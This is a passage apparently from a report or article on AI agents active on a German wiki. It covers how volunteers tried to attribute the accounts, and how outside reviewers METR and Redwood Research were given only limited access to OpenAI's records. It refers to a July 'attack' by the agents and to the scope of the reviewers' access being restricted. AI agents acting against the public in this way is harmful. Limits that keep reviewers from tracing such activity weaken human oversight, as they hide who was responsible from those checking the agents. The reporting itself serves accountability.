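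Volunteers can search only public pages and have to infer who sent the agents. Roughly half the accounts on the German wiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names. Reviewers with access to OpenAI's records could have determined who sent the agents. METR and Redwood Research had some of that access, but OpenAI limited them to a period that began on 26 June, four days after the main activity on the wiki stopped. If they could have chosen the dates, they might have found the wiki in August and questioned the description of the July attack as an outlier before OpenAI published it.
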